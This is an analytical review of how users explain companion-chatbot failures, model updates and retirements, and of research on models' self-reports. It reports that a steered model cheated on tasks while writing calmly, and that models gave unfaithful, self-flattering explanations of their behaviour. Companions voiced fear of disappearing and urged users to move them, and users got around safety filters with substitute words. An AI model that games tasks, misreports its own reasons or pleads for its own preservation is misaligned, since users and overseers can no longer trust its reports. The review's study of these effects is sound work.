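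Forum members suspect the company when a companion's writing is formal and correct. One member posted an intimate conversation in which a Replika shared his sadness until he wrote that he hated its creators. It then suddenly switched to a different, more polished voice, and he presented the exchange as propaganda from Luka, the company behind the app. For these readers, a flaw can count in a companion's favour. Rocha interpreted posts without counting them, so it is unclear how many members read errors this way. Members who call a companion "real" may also mean only that it resembles a person, not that it is conscious.

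The women in Depounti and Natale's study, who used Replika daily, sometimes treated unexpected output as evidence of a mind. They still carried on asking their Replikas about dinner and telling them about the housework, and several said in the same interview that Replika was only a machine. The study concerned their ideas about AI in general, and the interviewer did not ask systematically about errors. It provides much less evidence about forgetting, which nobody in the published extracts described as a sign of awakening.

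### Plain faults

A user can feel affection for a chatbot and still explain its failures in technical terms. Danisan's calmest participant called the chatbot "just a robot", felt brief, very slight disappointment when it forgot something, and did not mind repeating the information. According to Danisan's overview of the participants, the same person saw the chatbot as a friend, or even as something like a daughter.

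Another participant had turned to Character.AI out of loneliness and valued it as a space to be themselves without a mask, but considered it "just another robot" once the app was closed. When the bot contradicted an earlier part of the story, this participant repeated the correct version until the bot accepted it, and abandoned the bot if that failed. They also praised Character.AI's memory section and the option to pin messages. Loneliness was the main motive for only two of the twelve participants, this one and the one who spoke of dementia, and the two explained forgetting in opposite ways.

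Users who attribute a failure to a technical fault can look for a suitable remedy. One participant worked around the chatbot's limited context, the actual cause of its forgetting, by copying out the chat logs and condensing them into bullet points. But technical explanations can also be mistaken. The participant who complained of not being listened to also asked how a chatbot with so much computing power could fail at something as trivial as memory. Choosing which of a user's thousands of remarks to bring back at the right moment is a hard problem that computing power alone does not solve.

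What the chatbot forgets seems to matter as much as who the user is. Six of the twelve participants reported stronger reactions when it forgot something personally meaningful. One of them would hardly care if it forgot the colours they had discussed for a painting, but would mind if it forgot a nutrition plan or a situation at work. The participant who felt unheard also described the chatbot as just a machine. Researchers who sort people into those who see the chatbot as a mind and those who see it as a program will therefore misclassify some of them.

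Danisan's participants also differed in what they did afterwards. Three became more guarded about personal matters, and one of them said that by then "it's just the ones and zeros". Two others stayed as open as before or became more so, which Danisan links to their awareness that the chatbot is artificial. If that is right, the same awareness led one participant to confide less and others to confide freely.

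### What 14,081 forum records can show

Interviews and single conversations cannot show how common any of these explanations is. For *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) started with about 158,000 posts and comments from Replika forums on Reddit, written between March 2017 and the start of 2021. They used a language model to expand five search words, such as "glitch" and "broken", into 321 terms in five categories. They included every post or comment that contained at least one of these terms, and each could belong to several categories.

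They then measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores each sentence from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) by looking up its words in a list of emotional values.

| Category | Examples of terms | Records | Share of 14,081 | Mean sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional errors | "crash", "won't load" | 3,126 | 22.2% | +0.035 |
| Language processing | "scripted", "wrong name" | 2,868 | 20.4% | +0.074 |
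| Contextual understanding | "forgot", "not listening" | 1,800 | 12.8% | +0.069 |
| Lost progress | "reset", "memories gone" | 866 | 6.1% | +0.067 |
| Intimate language | "I love", "best friend" | 7,032 | 49.9% | +0.198 |

Vidler and Middleweek describe the last row as the dominant feature of the community. They also report that the 976 records containing both an intimate term and an error term had a mean sentiment of +0.080, compared with +0.055 for records with error terms only. They conclude that users love the companion and mourn its failure at the same time, as people do in a disrupted relationship, and that dissatisfaction with a product cannot explain such language.

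The 49.9% figure cannot support this, because the study included posts for intimate language alone, and thousands of them mention no error. If 7,032 records contain an intimate term and 976 of those also contain an error term, then 6,056 are intimate only, and the remaining 8,025 are the error records. About 12% of the error records contain intimate language. In the other 88%, people reported crashes, resets and scripted replies without using any of the 86 intimate terms.

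The same numbers support a better argument than the paper's. Among the roughly 150,000 posts without an error term, about 4% contain an intimate term, so intimate language is about three times as common in posts that mention errors. This may reflect a real connection between failure and feeling, but the way the posts were matched could also explain it. Long posts have more chances to match both lists. The lists also overlap, since "like a stranger" appears in both and "connection error" contains the intimate term "connection". The program also matched letters inside longer words, so "erp", the abbreviation for erotic role-play, matches "interpret". Nobody compared the results with a hand-sorted sample, so the size of these matching errors is unknown.

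The sentiment scores are even weaker evidence. "Love" has a positive value in VADER's word list, so posts selected for containing "I love" will score higher whatever else they contain. A post reading "I love this app but it keeps crashing" would fall in the overlapping group and raise its average without expressing any mourning. The gap between +0.080 and +0.055 is also tiny on a scale two points wide, and both averages are only just above neutral by the program's usual thresholds. After a December 2020 update that, according to the paper, users met with grief, the mean was +0.102, which is higher than the average for any of the four kinds of error.

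Even a perfect count of these terms would not show what users thought had caused the failure. The third category includes both "forgot" and "not listening", so it combines a fairly neutral description with an accusation. "Lost progress" covers vanished memories, but also missing coins, clothes and refunds. The two researchers also read posts, and their description of these is more useful here. Users complained of companions that kept asking about dead relatives or forgot a partner's name, complaints that closely resemble the invented example of the woman and her father. But the paper quotes no posts, to protect users' anonymity, so readers cannot see how those users explained the failures.

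The records also end before Replika's replies came mainly from large language models. "Scripted" was the third most frequent term, with 1,378 mentions, and users who keep receiving the same canned sentence have good reason to think of the companion as a machine. They have less reason to when a reply is fluent and merely leaves something out, so complaints about current companions may well mention moods and motives more often.

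### How people without a known bond respond

If attachment leads users to blame a companion's character or feelings, people without such a bond should do so less. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) provides a rough comparison. Erdal searched WildChat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, for cases in which users confronted the chatbot about an error over several turns. Erdal found 24 and analysed six closely. These six concern practical tasks and show no sign of a lasting relationship, though the users are anonymous and some may have had one.

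Several of these people treated the error as a malfunction. One asked about an asteroid, received the wrong catalogue number, and asked the chatbot whether it had hallucinated, the usual term for when a model confidently makes something up. When it denied this, the user disagreed and said that such systems were well known to hallucinate. Another user, who was writing about a Canadian court case, received several wrong summaries, pasted in 175 words of correct information, and thanked the chatbot when it finally produced a good paragraph. A third kept receiving a passage that was not in the ancient Greek text it supposedly came from. This user asked for the full section as a test and left without replying when the answer was wrong again.

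Others treated the error as misconduct. A user who wanted to get around the restrictions on an iPad received a series of dead links and asked the chatbot whether it had made up the websites. It said yes and apologised for misleading him, and he replied, "Dick move dude." He had told the chatbot at the start to make up answers when it did not know them. The confession did not prove intent either, because the model produced it in the same way as the links. The user who gave Erdal's study its title combined both views after receiving three wrong links to a laptop manufacturer's website, calling the chatbot a "robot" and then "mister" in the same sentence.

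People therefore do not need a bond with a chatbot to hold it morally responsible. But in these six conversations, no user suggests that the chatbot has changed towards them or stopped caring. The user who accuses the chatbot of deceit is complaining about links they have just tried, whereas the woman with Alaric was complaining about the course of a relationship.

The comparison does not show that attachment causes the difference. Erdal's users faced factual errors that they could check, while the companion users faced forgetting, coldness and tactless questions. Someone who asks for a driver download has not told the chatbot anything that would hurt them if it forgot. Erdal also selected users who kept arguing, though most people who receive a wrong link probably close the window.

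### Attachment or length of use

Attached users have usually spent a long time with their companion, and that alone could change how they explain its failures. A long-standing user has seen more failures, has told the companion more that it can forget, and can compare its current manner with how it used to behave. None of the studies described here separates the effects of time from those of attachment. Danisan concludes that sensitivity to forgetting depends less on how often people use a chatbot than on how they frame the interaction, but twelve participants are too few to compare the two, and the study did not measure attachment.

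Individual cases show that users can describe a chatbot in human terms without years of use. María had used Replika for just over four months when she described it as having a mind of its own, and the participant who spoke of dementia had started about a year before. Conversely, another of Danisan's participants had used ChatGPT since 2021, mainly for practical purposes and without giving it a persona. But Depounti and Natale recruited only keen users, so their study has no indifferent long-term users to compare with María.

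Time and attachment may have opposite effects on how users react to failures. Seven of Danisan's participants became more aware of the chatbot's limits as they kept using it, and one said the lapses had stopped being shocking. If people learn to expect faults with experience but take them more personally as they grow attached, a comparison of new and long-term users could find no difference even when both effects are strong. People who took the lapses hardest may also have left before researchers could interview them, which would make it look as if long-term users had become more tolerant.

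A study could separate attachment from experience by measuring attachment with a questionnaire, recording how long each person had used their companion, and showing everyone the same lapse. It would then compare the explanations of people with equal experience but different degrees of attachment. The lapse should probably involve something personal, since half of Danisan's participants reported reacting more strongly to such lapses, though impersonal ones annoyed people too.

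## How they explain updates, safety filters and retired models

Usually only the user notices when a companion forgets a name, but when a company replaces the language model behind its companions, thousands of them start behaving differently on the same day. Users who visit a forum soon find that other people's companions seem to have changed in the same way. A passing mood is then a poor explanation, and users need one that involves the company.

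### The companion and the system that runs it

Many users explain these changes by treating the companion as separate from the system that runs it. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, the 2026 analysis of companion communities, calls this the "user-companion-infrastructure triangle". In their view, the companion has a character, memories and wishes, and the company only owns the place where it lives. One user described a memory upgrade as "something she deeply wants for her own sake", referring to the companion. Another wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid", a companion app. During an update, a third user protested, "I am literally watching as they tear my companion apart piece by piece!" Some users also see the standard chatbot as separate from their companion and complain that it keeps interrupting.

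This picture is partly true, because a user can often copy the persona instructions, stored notes and old conversations and take them elsewhere. But a different model will continue the same text in a different tone. A small minority of users reasoned this way. One, who had an "AI family" on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, realised that the same characters on GPT-5 would have all the old memories but "wouldn't be the same beings".

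If a safety filter hands a message to a different model, the usual model doesn't write a reply to that message, so no warmer answer is being hidden. Users are mistaken when they suppose that an intact companion is still there behind the update, "trapped behind the Safety Layer", as one of them put it.

The researchers collected 307,717 posts, excluding deleted and empty ones, from five Reddit forums about Character.AI, Replika, chatbots in general and AI relationships. They used a language model to search these for accounts of a companion's ending or disruption and found 86,551 matches. They then read about 800 posts closely, in batches, until two batches in a row added nothing new.

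The paper's account of how users reason is more trustworthy than the language model's search for relevant posts. In a random test sample of 500 posts, the two lead researchers judged 50 to be on topic. The model picked out 68, or about 14% of the sample, and 41 of those were right. It picked out 28% of the full collection, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The claim of more than 80,000 posts about endings is therefore probably much too high. If the researchers' rate of 10% holds throughout the collection, the true number is nearer 31,000. The account of how users reason doesn't depend on this figure, because the researchers excluded irrelevant posts by hand. But they didn't count how many users reasoned in each way, so the finding can't be stated more precisely than "many".

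### One update, two responses

What users did after a change varied with how human they considered the companion, whether they thought the change was final, and whom or what they held responsible. The researchers used users' wording to gauge how human they considered the companion. Users who wrote "he" or "she", used a personal name and spoke of a soulmate tended to describe grief, while those who wrote "it" tended to describe inconvenience ("that is annoying to me"). Users could hold the company responsible, the companion, the two as a single thing, or themselves if they had chosen to leave.

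Suppose a company replaces its model overnight, and two long-standing users, Anna and Ben, both wake to a polite, tidy message that recommends a counsellor. Both have thought of their companions as partners for years. (The example is invented.)

Anna decides that the company has restricted her AI companion and that he is still himself underneath. If so, the change can be undone, and giving up would be disloyal. She asks a forum for prompts that bring back his old manner, pastes in his old letters, and starts again whenever he turns cold. Occasionally a reply happens to be warmer, and she takes it as proof that he is still there, but no result could persuade her that he is gone.

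Ben decides that his companion has permanently become someone else, so he thinks there is no one left to rescue. He rereads their old conversations and writes a farewell post. After some weeks, he either stops opening the app or starts again with a new character.

Real posts closely resemble Anna's case. One user kept archives of conversations, letters and "adventures" and fed them to the system, expecting the companion to "glitch, and die again". The user knew the effort was futile and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." The post also shows that users can talk of a companion's death without thinking the loss is final. Another user reported partly "reincarnating" a companion on Google's Gemini.

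Sometimes the companion itself seems to end the relationship, for example when a new safety filter makes it refuse to continue a romance. Users who blamed the company described a forced breakup and kept trying to reverse it. Users who thought the companion had made its own decision rarely tried, apparently because they felt they had to respect it.

The evidence for Ben's half of the contrast is inconsistent. The paper's text states several times that users who saw a loss as irreversible and attributed it to the companion turned to reflection and acceptance, but its summary table lists the usual response for that pattern as "Attempt fixing / Stuck in the loop". The table lists the same response for people who ended the relationship themselves, although the text describes them as more likely to move on. Only one of the table's seven patterns includes moving on. The most likely explanation is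 that someone copied one entry down the column, since the text supports its version at length with quotations and the abstract agrees with it. The researchers published no counts, so readers cannot check this.

The link between seeing a change as final and not trying to repair it also comes partly from the method. The researchers had to infer from each post whether its writer thought the change was reversible, and the clearest sign that a writer did was a request for help with a repair. They acknowledge that posts looking back on a loss seldom stated a view either way. Each post also shows only one moment. Ben may have spent a month attempting repairs, as Anna does, before he wrote his farewell. In that case, he stopped trying because the repairs failed, and only then decided that the loss was final.

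### Replika and Soulmate in 2023

On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the week before now answered, "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) recounts these events and estimates that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Users wrote about sexual rejection and heartbreak, and moderators of the Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

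Users could not easily tell who had caused the change. The blogger giovanh (2023), in *replika your money or your wife*, reports that features had begun to break in January, as Replika started to filter conversations. If that is right, the Italian order, which looks like the obvious cause, cannot explain the whole change. Users also had good reason to misjudge whether the change was final. On 12 February the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that the filters were "here to stay", but on 24 March the company let everyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version. This restored companions that some users, believing Kuyda, had already grieved and that others had refused to accept as lost.

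People who had never used the erotic feature noticed a difference too. TheGamer reported on a parent who had installed Replika for a non-verbal autistic daughter. The girl could tell it was behaving differently, and the parent took the app away because she "misses her friend" too much.

To measure how deep such bonds go, De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 users recruited from Replika forums to rate the companion alongside seven other relationships, including a stranger, a close relative and a favourite brand. These users felt closer to Replika than to their best human friend. The researchers then compared forum posts from before and after the update, and found more mourning and signs of worse mental health afterwards. They regard this as causal evidence, and it is stronger than a collection of anecdotes because users' own troubles did not determine when the update happened. But the comparison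 does not track individuals. The average post can become sadder even if most users feel much as they did, because upset people post more and a crisis attracts people who had never posted before.

They explain the reaction as a loss of identity, with users thinking that the original companion had gone. Earlier research on human identity supports this, finding that people see a change in someone's moral character or personality as a greater break than memory loss. Families of patients with degenerative brain diseases show the same pattern. This could explain why users often put up with forgetting but take coldness much harder. It also fits the comparison with dementia made by one of Danisan's participants, since someone with dementia is still the same person, while a partner who suddenly recoils from affection seems to be someone else.

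Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, develops the idea into a theory, mainly for robots that people will live with for years. Ru proposes that users weigh the features that survive a change rather than count them, and that the weights depend on the relationship. A voice, a typical way of responding and a shared history can each preserve the companion's identity, and one may make up for the loss of another. A private joke might matter more to one user than all of a companion's general knowledge. Ru presents this as a set of conjectures, and warns against assuming that the traits that matter most in humans also matter most in an AI.

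Some months after the Replika update, the developer of another companion app, Soulmate, shut it down. In *Deletion, Departure, Death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 of its users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. According to the Syracuse University iSchool, where Banks works, a few were only disappointed while others were distraught, and many turned for support to people who had also lost companions.

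Most of these users saved their companion's persona to recreate it on another service, often with the companion's help, although *"Death" of a Chatbot* implies that a closure this final should have led them to acceptance. They knew the app would not return, but many tried to save the companion because they saw it as separate from the app and thought it could survive. Banks found that coping depended on what people took a companion to be. Those who thought of it as something portable, such as an idea or a body of data, tried to move it, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as dead.

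### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, with little warning. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. It announced a second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. Because the service continued throughout, users could open the same app, with the same name and chat history, and get answers in a different manner. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

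Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, sorted 150 posts from the first two days, nearly all from the social network X, and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, suggesting that Japanese users define themselves more through relationships, but did not test other explanations, such as differences in who posts on X in each country. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 English posts from nine days in August and found relational attachment in about 27%. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a business built around the model's behavior.

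The largest count comes from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which covers 61,846 posts written between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

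None of these percentages shows how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users. Wu's 37% covers only posts that gave a reason, and the figure falls to 15% of all posts clear enough to classify. Lai's study used posts from just 381 accounts. Wu's used posts from 6,270 accounts, with an average of almost ten posts each. Wu classified the posts with a small OpenAI model and has so far checked only its classification of reasons, by comparing it with one human reader's on 200 posts. Agreement on the relationship category was moderate to good.

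Lai's study links blaming the company to talking about rights. Posts with complaints about a lost choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to mention rights, consent or users' say in decisions (28% against 15%). They were not clearly more likely to mention grief or friendship. Among the 31 posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% mentioned rights. Part of this link comes from vocabulary, because complaining of having no choice is close to claiming a right to choose. But the link is consistent with the demands that Wu counted. Among posts containing demands, 46% called for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% called for GPT-4o to be kept or restored, and 1% called for compensation or some other redress.

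Many of these protesters did not think their companion could be moved to another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai argues that this belief pushed people towards protest, because if the companion exists only in one model, the user can only press the company to keep that model running. Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives and ways of switching.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a different group. It analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, along with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants generally described updates as outside forces acting on the companion, not as the companion's own change of heart. Some felt the company had silenced it. Many moved their companions to Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer by copying over instructions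 and records of past conversations. One said that hers, now on Grok, "still says all the same things", if a little less poetically. Another said of the move, "I had to accept that he would be a little bit different."

The two groups probably differ because of how researchers found them. People who post under #keep4o are campaigning for one model, so they are likely to believe it is irreplaceable, and they have a reason to insist that it is even if they have doubts. Members of a forum about AI partners are there to keep a relationship going in whatever way they can.

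Most of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed used "anchor words", phrases from the relationship's past that they repeated after an update to bring back the companion's old manner. This may well work, since familiar phrases make a familiar style more likely. One participant wrote "glow" for "love" to avoid setting off a safety filter. Others added a note to the companion's instructions saying that they knew the relationship was a simulation. But one woman was unwilling to use trickery to override a companion's restrictions, which to her was "like trying to hack it".

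Several participants said their companions had encouraged the move to another service, or had expressed panic or a fear of disappearing. A language model readily produces such statements when the conversation is about its imminent removal, but someone who already believes the companion is separate from the company hears them as a plea for rescue.

Lee and colleagues also tracked the emotional tone of the forum, which rose slowly before GPT-5 and fell slowly afterwards, with only a small change at the release itself. Sudden grief would probably have caused a sharper drop, so the pattern suggests discontent that built up as restrictions continued. But the daily changes were very small, and the sampling may have contributed to the pattern, because the team combined the forum's most popular posts with its newest ones, and the newest were all written after the release. Not everyone regretted the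 change, and one survey respondent welcomed a companion who was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

### Whether users were right

The most common complaint about GPT-4o's successors was that they had lost its warmth or empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to measure this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 emotional conversations of ten turns each, on subjects including grief, panic attacks, loneliness and romantic attachment to the chatbot. They ran each conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, which were GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini (a small member of the GPT-5 family) and o4-mini (a reasoning model from between the two generations). An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies out of 10.

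| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

The differences in empathy between the models could have been due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising danger, and the models differed most in the middle of conversations, around the sixth and seventh turns. In one conversation they diverged sooner, when a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm began to disclose distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. But the newer models were also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice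 and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handle risk for a loss of empathy. Their evidence counts against the strongest version of the complaint, that newer models cannot recognise or acknowledge feelings. In the mental health conversations, the newer models scored slightly higher for empathy than the older ones. But the evidence is much less relevant to what attached users said they missed.

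The judge scored whether a reply recognised and validated an emotion, but not its tone, which includes humour, playfulness, pet names, spontaneity, and the length and rhythm of a message. Participants in the study by Lee and colleagues missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity in particular. Two replies can acknowledge a user's grief equally well even if one sounds friendly and the other impersonal. All three models also had a median empathy score of 9, which left little room for higher scores to show a difference.

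The conversations were also unlike those of attached users. The simulated user's lines were fixed in advance, so she could not react to a cold answer. The models had no persona, stored notes or shared past with her, only a short instruction to be supportive. The three models did not include the full version of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. The automated judge was a product of the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. The paper discloses these limits and the conflict of interest.

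Keeman and Keeman also argue that users grew attached to GPT-4o because it was the least predictable of the three models. It occasionally showed unusual understanding, and people remember peaks better than averages. The figures give this explanation little support. GPT-4o was erratic mainly in recognising crises, where its extremes were failures. Its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. The scores for o4-mini varied most, yet nobody campaigned to save that model. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users ever talked to o4-mini, which is possible but untested.

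In statements that Wu collects, OpenAI later acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", compared with GPT-4o, among the improvements in GPT-5. Users who felt that the new model kept them at a greater distance were therefore noticing a real change, and OpenAI probably intended it. The company had already treated part of GPT-4o's warmth as a fault when, in April 2025, it withdrew an update that had made the model overly flattering.

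Users were also right about rerouting. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional. In those cases, a user who complained that someone else had suddenly begun to answer for her companion was describing the event quite accurately, though she would have been wrong to conclude that the companion had lost interest in her.

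OpenAI's statements do not confirm users' beliefs about companies' motives. Some of the people Lee and colleagues spoke to thought the restrictions existed to protect AI companies from liability and did little for safety, and one #keep4o post blamed greed. Companies do have legal and commercial reasons for such decisions, but neither the posts nor the statements show how much those reasons mattered.

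### Designs for notice and closure

Most proposals for handling these events aim to soften the change or give the relationship a proper end. Naito recommends gradual rollouts, announced schedules and a short period when both the old and new models are available. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship from one model to the next. Ru proposes that developers identify the features that make a companion recognisable to its user and protect them during an update, subject to privacy and the user's control.

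*"Death" of a Chatbot* goes furthest towards giving users closure. The researchers drew screens for an imaginary companion shaped like a cloud, because people expect clouds to disperse. When the user has made some progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites her to consider ending the connection. The companion then proposes an ending and says the skills she has practised will stay with her. Next, a shared ceremony acknowledges that the companion mattered and states that it was not real. Finally, the app lists what she has achieved with other people. The researchers also want companies to assess the psychological effects of an update before releasing it, and to let companions mention coming changes in conversation.

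They say they have not tested any of these screens on users, and their findings give some grounds for concern. Users who believed that a company had made their companion break up with them felt forced apart and kept trying to undo the breakup. A farewell that the company wrote for the companion could easily look like another forced breakup. The paper also recommends letting users export their records, which would help someone like Ben remember but give someone like Anna more material for repairs.

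De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment on one remedy, the option to restore a companion's earlier identity, which Replika had offered in March 2023. They predicted that people who had this option would feel less strongly that they had lost the companion, and so would mourn less. However, restoration suits a withdrawn feature better than a closed service, and it may only postpone the loss, as with GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored for about six months.

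Nobody has run a comparable trial of advance notice, but these events provide some rough evidence. Soulmate's users knew that the closure was coming, and many spent the time saving what they could. OpenAI gave almost no warning in August 2025 and about two weeks in early 2026, and Wu's count of #keep4o posts peaked around the second removal. Notice evidently did not prevent protest, and it gave campaigners time to organise. The count doesn't measure whether notice made the loss easier to bear. Unlike the first removal, the second was permanent, so it might have provoked more protest however much warning OpenAI gave.

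## Where the explanations come from: the chatbot, the company and the forum

The woman whose companion asked about Father's Day three months after her father died will want to know why. She can ask the companion, which is the easiest source to consult but probably the least reliable. She can also look at what the company tells its customers, ask other users on a forum, or reread the description she wrote when she created the companion.

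### Asking the chatbot

When she types "Why did you say that?", the model again writes a likely continuation of the conversation, which now includes the hurtful question and her complaint. For a devoted boyfriend character, that continuation might be an apology with a human excuse, such as "I was upset and wasn't thinking."

Even a model with complete access to its own workings could not identify the cause of this failure, because nothing in the text it received showed that a note about her father's death was missing. Once she mentions the funeral, the model might correctly attribute the failure to its memory, but that would be a guess that any well-informed user could make.

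Other failures do start inside the model, so it matters whether models can report on their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed and concludes that any such ability is narrow and unreliable. It describes an experiment in which researchers showed models multiple-choice examples where the first option was always correct. The models began to favour the first option, but when asked why, they generally offered a rationalisation that left out the pattern. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines two apparent self-reports. It accepts one as introspection in a limited sense and attributes the other to mimicry of how people talk about themselves.

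The best evidence that models have some access to their own states comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, inserted patterns of activity representing particular concepts into running models and asked whether they noticed anything. With the best settings, the two most capable models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Another experiment is closer to the woman's question. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", in a model's reply, and the model then said it was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It was apparently checking its earlier internal state, but this led it to claim an intention that Lindsey had planted.

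The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, reports that they can contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question, and may be biased towards confirming whatever hypothesis they are given. A user who asks "Were you upset with me?" or "Did you run out of memory?" may therefore get a yes to either question.

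Reports of feelings are especially easy to influence. For *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task, in which the system rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. At each step the models rated their own distress from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as relieving "processing strain" but did nothing for the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although no attempt succeeded. A neutrally described tool had a smaller effect in every model. Szeider leaves open whether the models misreported their state or accurately reported a state that the description had changed. In either case, a companion that says it feels better after a kind word may still have the same fault.

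There is a reasonable case for taking "I was upset" more seriously. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. So something like an emotion can influence what a model does, whether or not it feels anything. But these patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently reading or writing, rather than a lasting mood, so "I've been upset since yesterday" describes them poorly. In some cases, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat while its writing stayed calm and methodical, so the emotion a model expresses may not be the one that affects its behaviour.

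When models describe themselves, they may largely be drawing on general knowledge about AI. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions were almost unrelated to what the models did (correlation 0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" on the same questions matched their own behaviour at least as well (0.28). The models also predicted better behaviour for themselves than for AI in general. Explaining a past error is a different task from predicting behaviour, but a companion's excuse could easily be both generic and flattering to the companion.

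An unreliable model can also give an insightful explanation. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) had six models match three exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then gave them the correct matches and asked what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had been the least accurate of the six and the most confident. Stereotyping may be the correct explanation, since the model tended to attribute the teenager's formal prose to an adult, but it could have inferred this from the correct answers. The study used only three texts, and Lee counted these explanations by searching for words beginning with "stereotyp".

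A better way to find a cause is to change something and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?*, typically taking 30 replies to each version of a prompt. In one case, a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause, which few users would have guessed, was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the request. With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

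The woman could do a rough version of this if her app lets her regenerate replies. If the new replies keep asking about her father's plans, the cause is probably in the text the model receives. She could then add a note about his death and try again. She would learn more from this than from asking the chatbot whether he was upset.

### What people want from an apology

People nevertheless like a chatbot to explain itself. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 162 people recruited online. Each read three short conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. In one the chatbot seemed to get the time of her booking wrong, in another it invented a citation, and in the third it suggested nursing or teaching although she had said she liked problem solving and teamwork. Alice objected each time, and participants then compared possible apologies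 two at a time, choosing one from every pair.

The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The empathic one acknowledged how the error might affect Alice, and the explanatory one gave a cause, such as a mix-up over time zones. The same correction followed each apology.

| Error | Order of preference | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three differences were statistically significant |
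| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic clearly came first, with no significant difference between the others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | No difference was significant after correction for multiple tests |

The explanation for the biased advice blamed stereotypes in the training data, and some participants thought this was an excuse. People who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, while those who most wanted to understand and control chatbots preferred explanations. Attached users may well want both an apology and an explanation, and "I was upset and wasn't thinking" offers both by expressing regret and giving a cause.

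The researchers wrote the explanations to fit the errors. A real chatbot's explanation may be wrong, and a user who judges it by how satisfying it sounds will not notice. The experiment therefore shows which explanations people like, but not whether those explanations help them understand a failure.

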